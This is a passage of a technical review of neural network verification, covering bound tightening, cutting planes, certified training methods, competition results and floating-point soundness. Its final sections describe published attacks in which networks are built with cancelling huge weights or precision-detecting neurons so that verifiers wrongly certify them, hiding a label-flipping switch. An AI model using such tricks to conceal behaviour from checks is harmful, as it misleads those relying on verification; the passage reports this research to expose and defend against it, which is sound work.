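D(β) is made up of straight segments whose slope never increases as β increases. The slope can change only at the breakpoints β = −pⱼ/gⱼ, where pⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. The maximum is therefore at β = 0 or at one of these breakpoints. The program sorts the breakpoints and picks the one where the slope stops being positive, which takes about n log n steps for n inputs.

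In the example, the neuron is x₁ + 2x₂, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 becomes −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. This gives

D(β) = −|1 − β| − |2 − β|.

At β = 0 the bound is −3, the same as without the constraint. It rises to −1 at β = 1, stays there until β = 2 and then falls. The best bound is −1, which is exact.

*Clip-and-Verify* points out that this is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem, which has a simple greedy solution. It starts at the corner (−1, −1), where the function is −3 and x₁ + x₂ is −2. The sum has to rise by 2. Each unit of x₁ adds 1 to the function and each unit of x₂ adds 2, so the greedy solution raises x₁ first. Moving x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the sum by exactly 2, and the function ends at −1.

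With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time and holds the others constant. The resulting bounds are always sound but may not be exact. In a test on one aircraft collision avoidance problem, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics card, while the commercial solver Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds. The average error was 0.00085.

### Shrinking the box

Running this calculation for every hidden neuron in every subproblem can still take too long. A faster alternative is to use the constraint to shrink the input box once, then use the smaller box for every neuron.

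To find a new limit on xᵢ, let the other inputs take the values that leave it the most room. The smallest possible sum of the other terms is

S = Σ (gⱼμⱼ − |gⱼ|rⱼ), over all j other than i.

The constraint then requires gᵢxᵢ ≤ −h − S. If gᵢ is positive, dividing by it gives a new upper limit, xᵢ ≤ (−h − S)/gᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, the division reverses the inequality and gives a lower limit. The program keeps the tighter of the old and new limits. With only one constraint, this gives the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs.

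In the example, this does not shrink the input box. The inputs that satisfy x₁ ≥ −x₂ form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the smallest box around it is the original one. The lower bound on x₁ + 2x₂ therefore stays at −3, even though the constraint removes half of the inputs.

Shrinking works much better on the running network's output bound. With IBP's hidden bounds and α = 0, a backward pass gives

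y ≥ 0.575 − 0.3125(x₁ + x₂),

whose minimum is −0.05. The right side is positive unless x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.84. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.84, so the remaining box covers only 0.64% of the original. Running IBP again on this small box gives z₃ ≤ −1.34 and y ≥ 0.2, which proves the property without a single split.

When the verifier splits neurons, it shrinks the box and evaluates the stored linear functions over it instead of propagating the hidden bounds again. This takes about 0.3 seconds per subproblem on the network where full propagation takes 10 seconds. The bounds can be looser than with full propagation, because the stored functions still use ReLU lines computed from the original hidden bounds.

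The program then uses a score based on BaBSR to select neurons for the more precise dual calculation. Selecting more neurons doesn't always save time. On the competition's TinyImageNet problems, selecting all neurons instead of 20 per layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 342 to 278 but increased the average time from 15.1 to 22.7 seconds.

### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

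The table shows results on three competition benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by splitting the input. The times are totals over the problems each version verified.

| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Shrinking | Shrinking and dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable controllers | Subproblems | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| | Time | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Subproblems | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
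| | Time | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems | Subproblems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |
| | Time | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The largest reduction in subproblems, 96%, shortened the total time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On the computer systems benchmark, the dual calculation removed few subproblems that shrinking had not already removed, and the total time was 80% longer than without clipping. Across the three sets, clipping verified only one additional property, which was in the aircraft benchmark.

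Clipping helped more on harder control problems, where the verifier checks whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large region. On one of them, the verifier did not finish within its three-day limit without clipping, but it finished in 58 hours with shrinking alone and in 22 hours with both methods. On a larger version, it finished only with both methods, in 29 hours.

Shrinking becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, because a single constraint rarely restricts any one input by much. The dual calculation doesn't have this weakness, but its memory use grows with the product of the numbers of subproblems, neurons and constraints.

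### Cuts from finished subproblems

Branch and bound normally discards a subproblem once it has proved the property there. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, a method that turns each of these proofs into a cutting plane, a linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without excluding any counterexample to the property.

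Suppose a verifier has proved the property for the case in which two neurons are both inactive. A counterexample must then have at least one of them active. In terms of the big-M variables, which are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this means

δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1.

If the finished subproblem fixed k neurons as active and some others as inactive, the cut requires the sum of δ over the active neurons minus the sum over the inactive ones to be at most k − 1. This excludes only that combination of states, so the cut is valid in every other subproblem. It can tighten the relaxation even where the verifier hasn't split these neurons, because the relaxation allows fractional values of δ.

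A cut with fewer neurons excludes more combinations, so BICCOS tries to remove neurons that the proof doesn't need. In the running network, suppose the verifier fixes z₁ and z₃ as active and finds that no input allows this. The resulting cut is δ₁ + δ₃ ≤ 1. But z₃ can't be active even when z₁ is inactive, so the verifier can drop z₁ from the cut and obtain δ₃ ≤ 0. This makes z₃ inactive in every branch and gives y ≥ 0.2.

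BICCOS also builds many shallow search trees before the main search to collect useful cuts. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which may not find any in time on large networks. Both methods use multipliers to add the cuts to the backward pass, much as β-CROWN does with splits.

Cuts tighten the output bound and clipping tightens the hidden bounds, so a verifier can use both. This table from *Clip-and-Verify* shows the percentage of images verified. The upper limit excludes images with a known counterexample.

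| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN, clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS, clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

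On the two larger benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, clipping helps more than cuts do, and using both works best. On seven smaller networks, adding clipping to BICCOS increased the share of images verified by at most one percentage point, and on four of them it made no difference to that share. On one of these networks, the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, clipping still reduced β-CROWN's average time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds, without verifying any more images.

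### Splitting the input along a neuron's boundary

Verifiers that split the input usually cut the box across one coordinate, which may never make a particular neuron stable. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The goal is to prove that the output is at most 1. The ReLU changes state along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains part of that diagonal. After n cuts that each halve the range of x₁ next to 1, the upper bound on the output is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

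A single cut along the diagonal solves the problem. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the output is x₂, and otherwise it is x₁, so it can't exceed 1 in either case. Splitting the ReLU would produce the same two cases. Many methods that split the input can only handle boxes, so Hjort and Rezine rotate the coordinates to make the cut a limit on one new input, and add a linear layer that converts the new inputs back. They find the limits of the new box by solving small linear programs that contain only the inputs and the cuts.

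The new box can be larger than the region it encloses. In the example, the upper bound in the rotated coordinates is still 1.5. The program has to record that the neuron is now active and recompute the bounds in the original coordinates, where the output simplifies to x₂.

For deeper neurons, the linear lower and upper functions usually differ, so a split can produce three subproblems. The neuron is certainly active where its lower function is positive, certainly inactive where its upper function is negative, and undecided in between. Because of the undecided region, the method may never finish.

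On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, this method needed up to 100 times fewer splits than ReluVal, which splits one coordinate at a time. The comparison isolates the effect of the splits, but ReluVal dates from 2018, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with current verifiers.

### More work before the first split

Another option is to spend more time on the initial bounds, which every subproblem inherits. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) do this in the verifier Marabou. They add constraints that link several neurons, but only two or three at a time. These constraints can overcome the convex relaxation barrier.

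Marabou selects the neurons using a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits. To find a constant that makes a constraint valid, it considers each combination of active and inactive states separately and keeps the loosest result, which holds in all of them. It then solves linear programs with the new constraints to tighten the bounds throughout the network. After each split, Marabou returns to DeepPoly, because repeating the whole procedure would take too long.

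With a limit of almost four hours per problem, this version solved 301 of 344 robustness problems on small digit classifiers, while Marabou with DeepPoly alone solved 202. The average time for solved problems fell from 751 to 619 seconds. A version that added such constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, so the neurons had to be chosen selectively.

The gain was uneven. One network with eight layers of 100 neurons accounted for 65 of the 99 additional problems solved, and on another network the two versions solved 18 each. On many easy problems, the extra work at the start made Marabou slower. Most of the networks also used activation functions other than the ordinary ReLU, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

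### What the competition shows

In the 2025 verification competition, each tool's score on a benchmark was a percentage of the best tool's points. With 16 regular benchmarks, the maximum total was 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Main method | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with network bounds | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
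| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | zonotopes, input and neuron splits | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | refined sampling | 593.3 | 1,439 |

Star sets describe the reachable values with linear constraints on shared variables. NeuralSAT's clause learning comes from logic solvers and, like BICCOS, records combinations of neuron states that can't lead to a counterexample. NNV scored higher than nnenum despite solving fewer problems because it entered 15 benchmarks and nnenum only 11. α,β-CROWN reached the full 1,600 in a second ranking that allowed a small tolerance for rounding in counterexamples.

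Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics cards. PyRAT came third on a machine without a graphics card, so one isn't essential for a good result. The ranking doesn't show how much clipping contributed to the winner's score, because the tools differ in many other ways, including how they search for counterexamples and how much their developers tuned them. α,β-CROWN had also won in 2024, before it included clipping.

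The ranking may also be out of date, because the 2026 competition was due to present its results on July 24 and 25 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

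## Can a network be trained so that cheap bounds are tight?

Training can tighten interval bounds by changing the weights instead of the bounding method. In the running network, IBP fails because its upper bound on z₃ is 0.5, although z₃ never exceeds −1.5. Lowering the bias of z₃ from −3.5 to −4 reduces this upper bound to 0, and IBP then gives y ≥ 0.2, which proves the property. The network's output stays the same for every input in the box, because a₃ is zero both before and after.

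Ordinary training would not make this change, because the bias of z₃ has no effect on the output at any allowed input and so its gradient is zero. But IBP's lower bound on y rises by as much as the bias falls, until the bias reaches −4. Certified training includes such bounds in its loss, so it gets a useful gradient.

### Putting the bounds in the loss

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, it equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Gowal and colleagues compute this loss twice, once from the network's actual outputs and once from the worst outputs that the intervals allow. In the worst case, the correct class gets its lower bound and every other class gets its upper bound. The training loss is

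L = κ · (loss at the original input) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst-case outputs).

The second loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss over the box. Suppose that y in the running network is the difference between two scores and that the original input is (0, 0), where y = 2.2. The ordinary loss is 0.11. IBP's lower bound of −0.3 on y gives a second loss of 0.85, and lowering the bias of z₃ to −4 reduces the second loss to 0.60.

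Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target. At ε = 0 the two losses are equal, so training begins as usual. The intervals of a new network widen so quickly from layer to layer that, if training started with the full ε, the worst-case loss would depend mostly on their widths. Training could then easily reduce that loss by shrinking the weights until the outputs hardly respond to the input. Using a larger final ε in training than in testing also gave networks whose robustness carried over better to new images.

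In 2018 this simple method beat more elaborate ones. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the verified error (the share of images not proved robust) fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. Gowal and colleagues measured these errors with the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, allowing ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear program and counted the image as an error if that failed too.

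### Starting with small intervals

The original schedule raised ε over hundreds of passes through the training data. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, by Zhouxing Shi and others, shortened it by choosing starting weights that keep the interval widths constant from layer to layer.

The estimate for random weights shows how small they must be. If the weights have standard deviation σ and each neuron has n inputs, the average interval radius grows by a factor of nσ/√(2π) per layer. Setting this factor to 1 gives

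σ = √(2π)/n.

For n = 512, σ is about 0.0049, compared with 0.0625 under He initialisation. The bounds are equally tight with either value, but with the smaller one the worst-case loss no longer explodes at the start of training.

Shi and colleagues also add a penalty that discourages wide bounds and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons while ε rises. They place batch normalization, which rescales each neuron using statistics from a batch of inputs, before every ReLU. Most later methods use all of these techniques.

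### A penalty on unstable neurons

Xiao and colleagues took another route. They kept adversarial training and added a penalty to make the network easier for an exact verifier. For each hidden neuron, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is negative only if the neuron is unstable, in which case it equals minus twice the area of the triangle relaxation. The penalty is therefore close to 1 for a large triangle and close to −1 for a neuron that is stable by a wide margin. Multiplying the signs of u and l would count unstable neurons directly, but the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

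With IBP's bounds on the example network, the penalty is 0.995 for z₁ and 0.64 for z₃. A small decrease in u reduces the penalty by about 2.1 times that decrease for z₃, but only 0.02 times for z₁. Training therefore concentrates on neurons that are already nearly stable. The bounds come from interval arithmetic or from the version that merges layers across active neurons. Both overestimate the number of unstable neurons, so the penalty covers every neuron that is truly unstable.

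Sparse weights had the largest effect on verification time. The table shows results on digits with changes of up to 0.1. Each row adds a technique to those in the row above.

| Training | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Removing small weights | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Removing rarely needed ReLUs | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
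| Stability penalty | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images with a limit of an hour each, while the others use a limit of two minutes. The stability penalty made verification 13 times as fast here and between 4 and 13 times as fast across the digit experiments. On larger boxes, the method had lower verified accuracy than the IBP training of Gowal and colleagues, with 80.68% against 91.95% on digits at 0.3 and 20.27% against 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although the two groups used different networks.

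### How IBP training changes the weights

Mao and colleagues explain why the bounds become tight with their ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius, in full propagation tightness. For a ReLU network the exact radius is hard to compute, so they consider a box so small that no neuron changes state. Let Dₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer k and a 0 for each inactive one. For a network with two hidden layers, the tightness of each output is the ratio of the matching entries of

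|W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁|·1 and |W₃|D₂|W₂|D₁|W₁|·1,

where the last 1 is a vector of ones. In the running network at (1, 0.5), every hidden neuron except the third is active, and y equals 2.2 − 2x₂. The true radius is 2ε. IBP gives 4ε because it misses the cancellation of x₁, so the tightness is 0.5. On a small digit classifier trained with ε = 0.05, this local measure differed from the exact one by less than 0.5% for boxes up to the training size, and by 2.2% for boxes twice as large.

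Training can lower the worst-case loss by weakening paths of opposite sign that cancel in the network but not in the intervals. Weakening them has little effect on the outputs. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss from the box never lowers tightness. Their experiments on ReLU networks are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, tightness rose to 0.98 under IBP training as they raised the training ε to 0.05, but hardly changed under adversarial training.

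### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that a tighter method can be a worse choice for the loss, even though it overestimates the worst case by less. They trained the same convolutional network on digits with five kinds of bounds and verified each result with the bounds used in training. The tightness score in the table measures how well each method certifies an ordinary network over a range of box sizes, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

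| Bounds used | Tightness score | Images certified, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| IBP for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

If one method's bounds are always at least as tight as another's, it certifies every image that the other does on any given network. With a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter method would therefore do at least as well. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem with tighter bounds to optimisation, and they identify two properties of the loss that make gradient descent harder.

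Some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. CROWN switches the slope of a ReLU's lower line from 0 to 1 when u exceeds −l, and both first-layer neurons of the running network sit exactly at this switch. If training lowers their biases slightly, CROWN's lower bound on y is about 0.2. If it raises them slightly, the bound falls to about −0.8. The gradient on one side of the switch does not reflect this drop. Symbolic intervals also jump, when an unstable neuron becomes active, but IBP and zonotope bounds are continuous.

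The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose training moves the first-layer weights by a step δ in a fixed direction. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. The upper line of a zonotope or CROWN has slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on δ, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. In the worst case, the bound for two hidden layers of 100 neurons can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

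The evidence supports this explanation but doesn't show how much each property matters. Jovanović and colleagues modified bounds to remove one defect, but none of the modified bounds outperformed IBP, often because the change made another property worse. Another of their tests showed that tightness still helps, but that enough discontinuities can outweigh it. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before its ReLU. A continuous version certified 80.0% of images, a slightly tighter version with a few discontinuities certified 81.8%, and one with very many certified 57.0%.

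Mao and colleagues' results suggest another reason why IBP's looseness does so little harm. IBP training removes much of it, so bounds that are very loose at the start of training can be nearly exact by the end.

The paradox also depends on the size of the box and on tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several methods with an automated search. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94% of images and plain IBP certified 55.99%. CROWN-IBP was also more accurate on unaltered images, and it worked best when it kept some weight on the linear bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, it had to return almost entirely to interval bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries to remove the obstacle by smoothing the loss, so that jumps and small local optima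 matter less.

### Bounding only part of the box

The most successful recent methods keep interval bounds but weaken their effect on training. SABR runs an attack to find an adversarial input, then applies IBP to a small box around it. This box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts its centre if necessary to keep it inside the original box.

In the running network, the worst input is (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1 in the small box. IBP on this box shows that z₃ is negative and gives y ≥ 0.2, which is the exact minimum for the full box. But if the attack had stopped at (0.5, −0.5), where the output is flat, IBP on the small box around that point would give y ≥ 2.2, which is not a valid bound for the full box. An unsound bound is acceptable in training because a separate verifier checks the finished network with sound bounds.

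TAPS applies intervals to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly offsets the underestimate from the other. MTL-IBP instead mixes two losses:

L = (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input) + α · (loss from IBP).

A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the score differences before computing the loss. De Palma groups these methods and SABR as expressive losses, meaning that one parameter, α, moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. The best α is often well below 0.1.

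Two newer methods also use a teacher, a network of the same shape that has already had adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist pushes the student's hidden values before the last layer toward the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the adversarial part of the loss with a comparison between the student's class probabilities at the attacked input and the teacher's at the original image. It leaves the IBP part unchanged. AD-CERT usually certifies more images than CC-Dist but generally has lower ordinary accuracy.

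### Current results and their cost

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) put the main methods into one library with the same network and careful tuning, which raised almost all the published results. The next table gives the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks that either Melis and colleagues or Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reported in June 2026. Certified accuracy is 100% minus the verified error. The last column shows a network of the same design with standard training.

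| Images and change per pixel | Method | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 98.53% | 99.25% | 99.50% |
| Digits, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 94.00% | 98.52% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.08% | 79.21% | 91.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 35.84% | 53.69% | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 30.67% | 39.75% | 47.96% |

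Progress since 2018 has been slow for large boxes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy for a ReLU network is less than 4 percentage points above that of Gowal and colleagues, and retuned IBP reaches 35.35%. SortNet reached 40.39%, but it isn't a ReLU network, and it limits how much its output can change with its input. The newer methods help much more at 2/255, where retuned IBP reaches only 55.99%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of up to 1/255, certified accuracy has risen from 6.13% in 2018 to 14.12% with CC-Dist.

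These figures are probably too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Differences below about half a percentage point also mean little, since repeated training runs vary by that much. AD-CERT's 93.98% on digits at 0.3 is therefore as good as the 94.00% in the table.

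The best networks trained on small boxes also need slower verifiers, while fast bounds are almost sufficient for networks trained on large boxes. The original MTL-IBP network for 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with fast bounds and 63.24% with branch and bound. For 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

### Are these networks over-regularised?

Critics of IBP training object that it restricts the weights far more than robustness requires. Interval bounds are exact only if the weights avoid most combinations of signs, and an accurate classifier may need some of those combinations. Mao and colleagues' comparison on a small CIFAR-10 network supports this objection. Its accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. COLT uses zonotopes and attacks but no interval bounds, and IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training.

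| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Ordinary | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

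Ordinary accuracy falls as tightness rises in both halves of the table. At 2/255, the networks with the highest certified accuracy have very loose intervals, so the objection is largely right for small boxes. At 8/255, the two networks with the tightest intervals have the highest certified accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found a similar pattern across more methods, where looser intervals always went with higher certified accuracy for small boxes, with no clear relation for large ones.

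A wider network gives training more freedom to satisfy the restrictions. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy in most of Mao and colleagues' tests, though usually by less than one percentage point. Adding layers beyond seven didn't help. IBP also switches off many neurons, because a neuron that is always inactive has a perfectly tight output. This isn't necessarily harmful, since TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did on digits with a perturbation radius of 0.1, and were still more accurate.

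IBP causes only part of the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training alone lowers ordinary accuracy from 91.27% to 78.71%, and AD-CERT's is another 25 points lower. A better verifier could add less than one point to the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy, because strong attacks fail on 36.69% of the test images and the verifier already proves 35.84% robust. The network's teacher classifies 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, and the attacks fail on 41.99%. But the verifier couldn't prove the teacher robust on any of the ten images that Melis and colleagues tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

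## Do the bounds survive rounding error?

Computed bounds can be unsound even when the method is correct, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and a computer rounds after almost every operation. Rounding affects both the bounds the verifier calculates and the outputs the network calculates.

Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It stores the constant 2.2 in the running network as roughly 2.20000005. Once a verifier has shown that a₃ is zero, it computes y ≥ 0.20000005, slightly above the true minimum of 0.2. The error is harmless here because only the sign of y matters and the margin is about four million times the error.

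### The error in a sum of products

In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most ρ. This limit, the unit roundoff, is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. (Most papers write it as u, which is the upper bound here.)

In a sum of n products, each term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard result that the product of n such factors differs from 1 by at most nρ/(1 − nρ), provided that nρ is below 1. Therefore

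|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ nρ/(1 − nρ) · Σ|wᵢaᵢ|.

For 4,096 terms in single precision, the factor is about 0.000244, so the error can be up to about 0.024% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. If the terms have an average absolute value of 0.1, that sum is about 410 and the error can be as large as 0.1. The result can be smaller than this error if positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

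Actual errors are usually far below this limit because upward and downward roundings partly cancel, but a sound bound has to cover the worst case. In half precision, where ρ is 2⁻¹¹, the formula gives no bound for 2,048 or more terms.

### A neuron wrongly marked as inactive

Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 activations, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1.0001. The first activation has an upper limit of 1 and each of the others has an upper limit of 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The exact upper bound is

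1 + 4,095 × 2⁻²⁵ − 1.0001 ≈ 0.000022,

so the neuron can be active. But the next single-precision number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so adding 2⁻²⁵ to 1 gives 1 again. A program that starts with the largest term loses all 4,095 small ones and computes an upper bound of −0.0001. The verifier then treats the neuron as always inactive and removes it. If a later weight is 100,000, the removed output could have contributed 2.2.

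A program that adds the small terms first gets the correct answer, about 0.000022.

### Which network is the guarantee about?

The order of summation also affects the network's output. A graphics card splits a long sum among many parallel threads and combines the partial sums. The grouping can depend on the chip, the software library and the size of the layer, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

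Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026) show how this can defeat even careful interval arithmetic. They add 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, and compute an interval for each order by rounding the lower end down and the upper end up:

| Order | Computed result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. But if the verifier uses the second order and the network uses the first, the network's result lies outside the verifier's interval.

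An attacker can use such differences to hide behaviour. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so a network can contain a neuron that detects which precision it is running in. Two verifiers announced in the slides, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, are designed to cover different orders of summation.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, which specifies the operations much more precisely than a file of weights does. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), existing tools for verifying software don't scale well to large networks.

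### Demonstrations that verifiers can be wrong

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports false results from a complete verifier on ordinary trained networks. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, on two small convolutional networks, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10 images.

They first darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find an allowed change that brought the margin between the class scores close to zero. Finally, they made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel and kept those that lowered the margin, until the network gave the wrong label.

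The search covered 320 cases, combining 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions in the software library PyTorch. It found a counterexample in 82 of them. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The search looked for images at the limit of what the verifier could prove, so these numbers don't measure the error rate for typical images.

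CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose, so this attack did not lead it to a false proof. Jia and Rinard then built a network on which CROWN was wrong too. They chose one neuron's bias so that its largest possible pre-activation was zero. CROWN marked the neuron as always inactive, but rounding made its pre-activation slightly positive at some inputs, which changed the label in all five implementations.

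Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced much larger errors by designing the whole network. Its key neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it and then adds a bias of 1, which gives an output of 1. But if the solver adds the bias before the subtraction, rounding removes the bias and the neuron seems never to be active. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 combinations of weights they tried, with each of three solvers.

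They used this neuron as a switch in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise predict. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test images were vulnerable to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the same figure as without the switch, although all of them were.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence: randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two huge weights then no longer cancel exactly. In about half of the cases, this turns the switch off permanently. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of the images. The classifier's accuracy didn't change. The defence works against this particular attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

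*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that exact arithmetic in the verifier is not enough either. Its certifier works in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It bounds how fast the class scores can change with the input, rather than bounding each neuron. Murray added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but 24 of those had counterexamples when the network ran in single precision. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the approved images had counterexamples.

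The same search found no counterexamples on the three original networks at the usual perturbation sizes. Rounding error is therefore much more dangerous when someone has an incentive to deceive the verifier than when a developer checks an ordinary network.

### Rounding outward and adding a margin

The classic remedy is directed rounding, in which a program rounds each result up or down instead of to the nearest number. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic supports this. If the verifier rounds every step of a lower bound down and every step of an upper bound up, the exact value stays between the two bounds. For the neuron with 4,096 inputs, rounding up adds 2⁻²³ at each small term and gives an upper bound of about 0.00039. This is looser than the exact bound of 0.000022, but the verifier correctly treats the neuron as unstable.

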